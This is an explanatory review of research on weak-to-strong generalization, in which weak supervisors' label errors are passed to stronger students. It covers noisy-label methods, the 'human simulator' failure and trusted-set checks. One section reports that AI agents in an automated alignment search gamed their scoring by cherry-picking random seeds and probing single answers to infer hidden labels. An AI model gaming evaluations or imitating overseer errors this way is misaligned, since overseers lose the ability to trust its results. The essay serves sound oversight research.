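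In their example, Falcon 7B, a small language model, answers questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The researchers fine-tuned the more capable GPT-3.5 on such answers. It learned the style, but when they asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct", it only said in pirate language that it would help. The original GPT-3.5 had answered the question easily.

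They also proved a lower bound for a linear version of the problem, in which fine-tuning pulls the student towards the weak labels while a penalty of strength η keeps it near its starting point. When the weak supervisor is biased, the student's expected error is at least

[1/(1 + η)]² × (weak supervisor's squared bias) + [η/(1 + η)]² × (starting model's squared bias)

plus a further term that is never negative. If both squared biases are 0.4 and η = 1, the first two terms add up to 0.2. That leaves room for some improvement, but no choice of η brings the error to zero, because an average of two biased models is still biased in general. The result is consistent with the misfit theorem. Both models here are linear, so without the penalty the student can represent the supervisor's bias exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem promises no gain.

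Somerstep and colleagues propose relabelling the data before any fine-tuning. They put a few of the weak answers into the strong model's prompt as examples and have it answer the remaining questions itself. GPT-3.5 inferred from the examples that it should talk like a pirate, and it named Paul Newman. A student can then train on these refined answers. This fits Burns and colleagues' hope that weak labels only have to bring out an ability the student already has. The method is therefore limited to what the strong model already knows.

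The method relies on the weak examples indicating the right concept. A false statement about an actor does not make the pirate style harder to recognise, but the code reviewer's errors could indicate the wrong concept. Suppose the strong model can represent both "safe" and "looks safe to this reviewer", and its prompt contains 20 of the reviewer's labels, two of which are wrong because the code has flaws the reviewer doesn't know about. All 20 labels fit the second concept, but only 18 fit the first. If the model assigns a random error rate of 10% under the first concept and 1% under the second, the labels have a probability of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or 0.0015, under the first and 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, under the second. The labels are therefore more than 500 times as likely under "looks safe to this reviewer", and more labels of the same kind would increase that ratio.

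## Systematic errors in training and in model selection

The code reviewer's mistakes are most harmful when the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by training students on sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

One of their experiments used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a text. The texts were science questions from the SciQ dataset. The weak supervisor's probe used only the first k of these numbers. The student's probe used more, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labelled questions, then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

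Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They also agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they had copied errors. For example, if a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student agrees with it on 85, at least 15 of those shared answers are wrong.

The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. Students trained on these were about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, so premise 2 can hold for some errors in a set of labels and fail for the rest.

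Burns and colleagues also varied the errors in several of their ordinary language tasks. They flipped as many correct labels as a particular weak model would get wrong, and chose which ones in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest inputs
- on the shortest inputs
- where a strong model trained on ground truth was least confident
- where that strong model was most confidently right

These sets all had the same share of errors, but how much students improved on their labels varied widely between them. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the labels came from a real weak model, they often improved at first and then started to learn its errors. They learned the errors much faster when the errors were on the longest inputs. A student can fit such labels perfectly by giving the opposite answer on long texts and the correct answer on all others.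 Estimating the labels' accuracy would not distinguish this set from the one with random errors.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The table shows the average PGR with plain training and with the confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions.

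| Task | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.046 |

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.2 is a gain of 6 percentage points and a PGR of 0.002 is a gain of 0.06 points. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect was small and uncertain. The test puts the overseer's verdict in the prompt, which nobody would do in a real system, but it matters because a capable model might be able to work out the verdict without being told.

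### The human simulator

Burns and colleagues worry that "what a person would say about this" will be very salient to future models, a concern they call imitation saliency. A concept is salient to a model, roughly, if the model already represents it so clearly that a little training brings it out, although they note that the term still lacks a good definition.

They trace the idea to theoretical work by Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a superhuman model to reveal what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions. That work describes a failure in which a model trained on human judgements becomes a "human simulator", predicting what a human would say instead of giving its own best answer. In the code example, the simulator has learned the rule "looks safe to this reviewer". It gives the same answers as an honest model on every program that the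 reviewer judges correctly, so nobody can tell from those programs which model the training produced.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, which gives some reason for optimism. This surprised the researchers, since the larger models had more capacity to fit the labels and trained without early stopping. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones when data is limited. Earlier work on distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, had also found that models are surprisingly bad at reproducing each other's predictions.

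This may not hold when the overseers are people, because models trained on human writing may imitate human errors much more easily. Even in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, large students sometimes learned their supervisors' errors. On the preference data used for ChatGPT, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data.

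More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a person's opinion can be more salient to a model than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* examines methods meant to get true answers from a model without labels for the task. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, a set of school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or unusual verb tenses. The methods became less accurate when the added feature was highly salient to the model, and the character's opinion was the most salient of the three.

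The same problem occurred with statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was whether they were factually correct. In the mathematics experiment, the character's opinion was written into the prompt, so the result does not show that a model would infer and follow an unstated one. But it does show that a method meant to find the truth can find someone's opinion instead.

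### Which errors students inherit

Theorists have recently tried to describe more generally which errors a student picks up from its teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses high-dimensional linear regression and finds that the student copies its teacher's error one-to-one in the directions of the data it learns well, and suppresses the error in the rest. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests a more general condition than regularisation or early stopping. Under this condition, some resource that both stages of training depend on is limited enough to exclude the teacher's error but not the correct answer. That balance may be hard to find for the code reviewer, because whether a program is safe and whether it looks safe depend largely on the same features.

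Li and Cai also used a simulation to test how well a supervisor's accuracy predicts its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. They constructed this example themselves and do not establish how common the problem is in practice.

**Spurious correlations.** A common kind of systematic error comes from a pattern in the training data that doesn't always hold. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background and fail on a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether a student corrects such errors. The answer depends on the share of unusual cases in three sets of data:

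- η_ℓ, in the data that trained the teacher
- η_u, in the data that the teacher labels for the student
- η_t, in the test data

In their regression model, if teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways, the background adds an amount proportional to (η_t − η_ℓ)² to the teacher's error and (η_u − η_ℓ)² to the student's. Suppose unusual cases make up 40% of the teacher's training data (η_ℓ = 0.4), 10% of the data it labels for the student (η_u = 0.1) and 50% of the test data (η_t = 0.5). This part of the error is then nine times as large for the student (0.09 against 0.01). The student still gains by filtering out some of the teacher's random error, but if typical and unusual cases differ enough, its extra background error exceeds that gain, however many labels it gets. When η_u = η_ℓ, the student always beats its teacher with enough labels.

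Experiments with pretrained vision models on four image collections followed the same pattern. When the teacher had seen few unusual images, students outperformed it if their own data was just as unbalanced, but the gain was smaller if their data was more balanced. The researchers then retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, using generalized cross-entropy, a robust loss from the noisy-label literature. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by between 4% and 12% on average, depending on the collection.

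So a noisy-label method can help with errors that are not random. However, the theory assumes that both teacher and student can represent the correct answer, and that the teacher makes errors because it has too little data. The code reviewer instead lacks expertise, which labels for more programs of the familiar kind would not provide.

**Labels written under time limits.** Most of these experiments use small models as supervisors. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, also used people and limited their time to make their work less reliable. Online workers had one to two minutes to write an answer to each of 1,000 everyday instructions. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the answers, then gave workers 30 to 60 seconds to choose between an original answer and one written by a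 model that had not trained on that instruction.

In over 20% of cases, workers preferred the model's answer and were at least moderately confident in their choice. One worker had described a "random forest" as a kind of natural forest. The model correctly explained that it is a machine learning method, and another worker chose this explanation, which then replaced the original in the training data. Repeating this replacement and retraining the model improved it further.

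Ye and colleagues describe errors in such tasks as systematic, caused by faulty reasoning or social bias, and think traditional noisy-label methods may not handle them well. Their experiments with small models as supervisors partly support this. The student models outperformed their supervisors, but they also learned some of the supervisors' errors and did much worse than models trained on correct answers.

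The human study is encouraging, but its workers were short of time, which the researchers acknowledge is different from lacking ability. The worker who misunderstood "random forest" could have looked it up, and even hurried workers seem to have compared answers fairly reliably. The method improves the data as long as people choose the better answer more than half the time. But a reviewer who cannot recognise the flaw in a program may well prefer that program to a sound one if it looks tidier, and would make the same mistake on similar pairs.

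### Choosing a model with wrong labels

Researchers also use labels to choose between trained models, and according to premise 3, they can do this without ground truth. Symmetric noise does little harm because it leaves the ranking of models unchanged. On a two-class test with a share ρ of the labels flipped, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a.

Systematic errors require another quantity. Let s be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. The labels are right on a share 1 − ρ of the items, and the model is wrong on 1 − a − s of the items in that group. Both are therefore right on a − ρ + s of all items. The measured accuracy adds the items on which both are right to those on which both are wrong:

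measured accuracy = a − ρ + 2s

If the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, then s = ρ(1 − a), and the formula reduces to the one for random noise. The table shows what happens when 20% of the labels are systematically wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Items where it shares the overseer's error | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the overseer's | 90% | 2% | 74% |
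| Copies half of the overseer's errors and makes no others | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Copies the overseer exactly | 80% | 20% | 100% |

When a model stops copying one of the overseer's errors and answers correctly, its true accuracy rises, but its accuracy measured against the overseer's labels falls by the same amount. If models differ only in how many of these errors they copy, the least accurate model therefore gets the highest score. A larger test set with the same kind of errors makes it more certain that the least accurate model will be chosen.

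The choice of when to stop training has the same problem. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping when ground-truth accuracy peaked raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping according to held-out weak labels was 10 points worse than this, so it achieved only about a third of the possible gain. They call stopping on ground truth "cheating" because an overseer of superhuman work could not do it.

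Using the models' predictions without any labels does not solve the problem either. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one of Li and Cai's two indistinguishable worlds and the reverse in the other. Any procedure that must decide from unlabelled data whether a student beats its supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

### What a small trusted set can check

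A common remedy is to obtain a small set of labels known to be correct and use it to compare the models. In favourable cases this takes few enough labels that most projects could afford them. Li and Cai simulated the problem of deciding whether students would beat the supervisors that trained them, with at most a 10% chance of getting any of the comparisons wrong. When all the comparisons depended on the same unknown quantity, 100 to 110 correct labels were enough for between 2 and 256 comparisons. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256.

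Rare cases are harder to cover. Suppose the inputs fall into separate types, where type ℓ makes up a share p_ℓ of them and the correct answer is a number no larger than B_ℓ in size. With n randomly chosen correct labels and no noise, Li and Cai prove that even the best selection method can lose, in the worst case,

Σ p_ℓ B_ℓ² (1 − p_ℓ)ⁿ

compared with the best choice of supervisors. The factor (1 − p_ℓ)ⁿ is the chance that the trusted set contains no example of type ℓ. If one program in 1,000 has a particular kind of flaw, a trusted set of 1,000 programs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 5,000 programs, the chance falls below 1%.

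Using a trusted set assumes that someone can correctly label whatever the sample contains. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 programs have flaws that no reviewer can recognise. If the trusted set comes only from the other 900, an honest model and a human simulator both score 100% on it. Enlarging the set doesn't help, because the two models disagree only on the 100 programs it excludes.

The reviewers may not be able to leave those programs out, because a program with an unfamiliar flaw looks to them like a sound one that was easy to check. Some of the 100 will therefore probably end up in the trusted set with the label "safe", and the honest model will lose points for calling them unsafe. A trusted set works well when experts could judge every case but have time for only a few, as in most research on noisy labels. It does not solve the problem when some cases are beyond all the available experts.

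### From easy cases to hard ones

Even so, a model trained only on easy cases with correct labels might learn the general concept and apply it to hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization. The labels contain no errors for the model to copy, but none of them cover the hard cases.

They tested this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300 and tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2,000 or more, the trained models did about as well as the same models without this training, or slightly worse, but an overseer who could check only the easier puzzles would have seen only the improvement.

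The results on language tasks were more positive. The researchers defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably answered it. For a fixed number of training examples, including harder questions generally raised accuracy, but large models trained only on easy questions often did well too. In another test, the researchers had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. These models generalized very well to the harder questions, although this may partly reflect errors in the ranking, because GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even when the extra text made them easier.

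Canavan and colleagues provide newer and less encouraging evidence. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, for which correct labels are easy to get, and applied it to harder tasks. They compared it with methods that use no labels at all, in three situations that an overseer might face:

- The data has a feature more salient than the truth, like the character's opinion.
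- Nearly all the examples belong to one class, as when 99% or 100% of the command sequences available for training are harmless and the model must learn to spot malicious ones.
- Some questions have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed political opinions with mathematics problems to see whether a method would be less confident about the opinions.

No method did reliably well in any of the three. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding easy labelled examples to an unsupervised method, helped only partly. The unsupervised probes also had a slight advantage in the comparison, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

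They could measure these failures only because they had correct answers for the hard cases. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) stress in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an overseer without such answers must predict how a model trained on easy tasks will behave on hard ones. They are concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria and that humans systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system.

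Science has often corrected errors shared by a whole field. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Similarly, a program that passed review can later crash in use and reveal an error. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in many fields, but they argue that it is not a safe way to find errors in a safety assessment of a powerful AI system, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

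## Noisy-label methods tried on weak-to-strong tasks

Researchers developed most noisy-label methods for errors that a student cannot predict, but a weak model's errors are often predictable. The methods might still help, and several groups have tested this directly since 2023.

### The main results of 2023

Burns and colleagues found that when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the performance gap between them. In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size, and fell as the student grew. On the preference data for ChatGPT's reward models, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This task is the closest of the three to how companies train assistants, and the researchers concluded that RLHF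 would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

A different remedy worked best on each task. The confidence loss worked best on language tasks, where it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A chain of models, in which each student labels data for a slightly larger one, worked best on chess. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preference data, where students improved most if they first trained on its text without the labels.

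### The confidence loss as a form of bootstrapping

Let f be the probability that the student gives to the answer "true", w the probability that the supervisor gives to it, and f̂ the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probability f and a target q:

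CE(f, q) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

Since q appears only as a multiplier, a weighted sum of two cross-entropies equals one cross-entropy with the weighted average as its target:

L = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αf̂)

The student trains on a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current prediction. Burns and colleagues note in an appendix that this resembles Reed and colleagues' bootstrapping. The most successful method on language tasks was therefore already close to a noisy-label method.

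Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0. The target is 0.7 with plain training, 0.35 with α = 0.5, and 0.175 with α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students. This last target is slightly below the student's 0.2, so training pushes the student further from the supervisor. Once α reaches one half, the target can never favour the supervisor's answer when the student's rounded prediction contradicts it. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training so that the student could learn from the labels first.

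The loss largely worked as intended. Students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. But smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training.

The rounding also depends on the share of "true" examples, which an overseer may not know. The researchers set the cutoff so that half of each batch counted as "true", which was right for their balanced datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions. The code reviewer passes programs with unfamiliar flaws, so an estimate based on the reviewer's labels would overstate the share of safe programs.

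### What failed in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues also tried several methods from the noisy-label literature and related fields, with mostly negative results.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Generalized cross-entropy, a loss that reacts less to implausible labels | No improvement over ordinary cross-entropy |
| Random noise added to the weak labels | Students copied the labels less closely, especially early on, but ended up no better |
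| Stronger weight decay and dropout, two common forms of regularization | No significant improvement |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how far the weights can change | No improvement |
| A penalty for answering a question and its paraphrase differently | No improvement on a selection of language tasks |
| Training only on the 5% to 20% of labels in each class with the highest supervisor confidence | Helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but no longer did at 70% to 80% |

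The researchers don't explain why generalized cross-entropy failed, but its formula suggests a reason. It greatly reduces the slope of the loss only for labels to which the student gives a very low probability. For a label with a probability of 0.6, setting q to 0.7 only reduces the slope from 1.7 to 1.2. The loss therefore gives much less protection against wrong labels to which the student assigns a fairly high probability.

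The paraphrase result is more surprising, because the expansion theory of weak-to-strong generalization depends on students treating similar inputs alike. Large pretrained models may already do this well enough that a penalty adds little.

These experiments were all preliminary, and the researchers did not fully tune each method. They also note that regularization could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well, as a model supervised by people might.

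### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with two openly available models, Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The group began with 25 language datasets and dropped four on which every model was almost perfect. The student outperformed its supervisor on all of the remaining 21.

The team then tried to widen the student's lead in three ways.

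- **Relabelling.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy trained on the new labels. The team did this twice. In another version, simple classifiers that read the student's internal activations supplied the new labels.
- **Filtering.** The team removed the examples whose weak labels disagreed most with such a classifier, usually 10% of the data. It also tried TopoFilter, a noisy-label method that keeps examples lying close to others with the same label.
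- **New losses.** The team tried the confidence loss, a penalty on uncertain predictions, and training only on examples about which the student was still unsure.

None of these methods gave a reliable gain, and those based on simple classifiers did worse than plain training on many datasets. EleutherAI also warns that after many rounds of relabelling, a student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

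The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If both losses were equally good and the datasets independent, it would do better on 16 or more about once in 75 tries. But tests that also consider the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that the confidence loss did worse by relatively large margins on the other five. The team called the evidence weak. It had not expected a large effect, because the original experiments showed little benefit for models of about these sizes.

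EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out almost everything the student knows about these tasks. It also argues that an overseer would need something like a validation set to confirm that a superhuman model had generalized in the desired direction. This check would need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Comparing losses on the same tasks

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) compared several losses with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. In the table, the PGR before the slash is for a GPT-2 supervisor, and the PGR after it is for a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA has questions that need common sense.

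| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 / 0.59 | −0.11 / 0.33 | 0.27 / 0.21 |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Selective method | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.45 |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its supervisor, at 62.2% against 64.9%. The student had reached only 65.9% with plain training, so its own predictions were probably not good enough to correct the labels. With the better supervisor, the same loss nearly doubled the PGR. An overseer without correct answers would find it hard to tell whether the loss was helping or hurting.

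Reverse KL swaps the supervisor and student in the usual loss. If w and s are the probabilities that the supervisor and the student assign to each answer, ordinary training minimises Σ w log(w/s) and the reverse version minimises Σ s log(s/w). Ordinary training heavily penalises a student that rules out an answer the supervisor considers possible, whereas the reverse loss lets the student ignore the supervisor's less likely answers. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reverse losses beat the ordinary ones in most settings. They also proved a version of the misfit theorem for reverse KL, under the same assumptions.

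These losses protect more against errors in the supervisor's uncertainty than against errors in its most probable answer. The related reverse cross-entropy, −Σ s log w, is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the supervisor's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, a student flexible enough to minimise this loss on every input will be confidently wrong.

Lang, Huang and Li's own method did best in all six comparisons. It trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student is trained on its own answer. Otherwise it is trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. Without the prediction step, the PGR on CosmosQA fell from 0.45 to 0.21, no better than plain training. That step requires questions with correct answers from other datasets, so much of the gain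 came from ground truth on other tasks.

### Filtering labels and answering again

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-stage method on mathematics problems. A weak model answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The researchers keep only the questions on which enough of the ten answers agree, and fine-tune the strong model on those. The fine-tuned model then answers the discarded questions. The researchers add its most consistent answers to the training set and fine-tune the original strong model on the expanded set.

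The table shows the PGR on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Models and test | Plain training | After filtering | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B, MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

The gains in accuracy are less dramatic than the gains in PGR. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. The gap between the weak model and the ceiling was only about 5.6 points, so a 6.3-point gain moved the PGR from nearly zero to above one.

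As Shi and colleagues raised the agreement threshold for keeping a label, more of the remaining labels were right, but the student eventually got worse. The average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The second stage brings back some of the harder problems, but it also needs a filter, since adding all the new answers usually lowered accuracy. The best thresholds varied a lot between tasks, and Shi and colleagues found them by experiment, which would be difficult without correct answers.

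Their filter assumes that a model's answers vary when it is wrong. This is often true of arithmetic slips, which lead to many different wrong answers. But if a weak model misunderstands a problem in the same way all ten times, its answers agree and the wrong answer passes the filter.

**Learning which labels to trust.** In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) try to detect such errors from the supervisor's internal activations. They train a small network on a dataset with known answers to predict from these activations whether the supervisor's answer is correct. They then apply the network to a dataset without known answers and train the student only on the labels it rates as most reliable.

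The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples, with accuracy in per cent. "Random selection" means weak labels without a filter.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Before training | Random selection | Trust filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
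| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The filter clearly helped in some cases, especially the first, where unfiltered labels had added less than a point. These figures also show that PGR can overstate how much weak labels help. In the second row, the supervisor was 52.6% accurate, so the student had a PGR of 0.78 before it saw any weak labels, and 0.97 after training on unfiltered ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead start from the untrained student's performance and measure what share of the improvement from correct labels each method achieves. By that measure, unfiltered labels recovered 87%.

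In the last row, filtered weak labels beat correct ones. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but corrected the 4.7% of moves that the dataset marked as wrong, the student's score barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the filter chose. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone does not explain the gain. A ceiling model trained on randomly chosen puzzles seems to understate what correct labels can do.

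Trust functions carried over well between datasets with the same format, such as two sets of multiple-choice questions, and poorly between formats, such as from multiple choice to chess. For choosing how strict to be, the researchers propose a small set of correct labels from the new task. If a share r of the n checked labels above a threshold is wrong, the true share is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

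r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

With 5% observed errors and δ = 0.05, about 600 checked labels above the threshold bring this limit down to 10%. The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance, and choosing the best of many thresholds weakens it.

### A search by AI agents

Wen and colleagues ran the largest search for better methods, using AI agents. Human researchers had tuned earlier methods, including training only on confident weak labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 0.97 in five days (800 hours in total across the copies), at a cost of about $18,000.

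The researchers describe five of the agents' methods in detail, and four of them resemble noisy-label methods.

| Method | PGR | Closest older idea |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search: find a direction in the student's activations that gives consistent answers when the two responses swap places, then refine the student for the same consistency | 0.93 | Mostly unsupervised learning |
| EM posterior: estimate when the supervisor errs, and correct its labels | 0.78 | Transition matrices and the Dawid–Skene algorithm |
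| Overlap density: keep the half of the data whose labels best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 | Sample selection |
| MDL curriculum: train on confident labels first, then on everything | 0.68 | Learning from probably correct labels first |
| Epiplexity: soften the labels of examples on which the loss hardly falls during training | 0.62 | Detecting wrong labels from training losses |

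The EM posterior method is the clearest case of transfer. It starts with the strong model's own preference between two responses, which serves as a prior probability. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to prefer response A when A really is better and when it is not, and lets both rates depend on features of the example, such as the supervisor's confidence. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers A. If the supervisor prefers A in 80% of cases where A is better and 20% of cases where it isn't, the new probability is

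0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

If the rates are 55% and 45%, the supervisor's opinion carries little information and the result is 0.34, close to the prior. The student trains on these probabilities, and the algorithm then re-estimates the error rates from the student's predictions.

Noisy labels alone are not enough to estimate how often they are wrong, so this method relies on the strong model's preferences for the missing information. In the production-scale test, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and a chat dataset at Anthropic, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and the method did not clearly improve results. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they only asked it to choose between "A" and "B" in a single step.

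Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the production test used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. According to the study itself, the test used the EM posterior method, which had scored 0.78. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would also have failed.

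That method did transfer to other tasks with the small models. With some retuning, it reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code score is about twice the human baseline that Anthropic gives for that task. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse, because it depended on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

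The search relied heavily on ground truth. The researchers acknowledge that their test set was effectively a validation set, because the agents could check their PGR without limit. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others changed a single answer at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but the agents also used the scores of honest submissions to learn which ideas to keep. The result of 0.94 on mathematics is evidence that the agents found more than quirks of one dataset, but not that anyone could have found the same methods without the scores.

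### New information, scale and human overseers

Some noisy-label methods improve weak-to-strong training much more than others. The ones that helped most added information that the weak labels lacked, either from the strong model's own knowledge or from correct answers to other questions. Methods that only changed how the student trains on the labels, such as generalized cross-entropy and dropout, helped little. This fits the theory of noisy labels, in which ordinary training is close to optimal unless another source of information is available. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for regression when the pretrained model and the weak labels are both biased.

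Methods that use the student's knowledge can also fail, as EleutherAI's filters did. Nearly all the positive results depended on correct answers at some point, to train a classifier, choose a threshold or decide which method had worked. This supports premise 2 but weakens premise 3.

Most of the later experiments used students with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether they understate or overstate how well the methods would work on larger models. The confidence loss helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor, so EleutherAI's weak result is little evidence about frontier models. But the production test suggests that a method that works well on small models may do nothing for large ones.

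The supervisors in all these experiments were also models, and some of the methods require this because they use the supervisor's activations to decide which labels to trust. Human supervisors, such as code reviewers, could instead be asked how confident they are, but reported confidence was a poor guide in a chess experiment with a model supervisor. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected puzzles by the confidence that Qwen3 0.6B reported, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 33.4%, compared with 38.1% when puzzles were chosen at random.

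## Label errors that the trained model brings about

Premise 4 holds in most of the experiments described so far, because the supervisor finished labelling before the student's training began. In RLHF, training rewards the student for producing outputs that people approve of, so outputs they wrongly approve of can become more common.

Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects a model's outputs. Half of the outputs are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of those. Another 49% are plainly wrong, and the reviewer accepts 10% of those. The last 1% are wrong in a way the reviewer cannot see, so the reviewer always accepts them. The reviewer judges about 89% of the outputs correctly (0.9 × 50% + 0.9 × 49%). If these outputs were a fixed dataset, a student that learned the most common label for each of the three kinds of output would misjudge only 1% of them.

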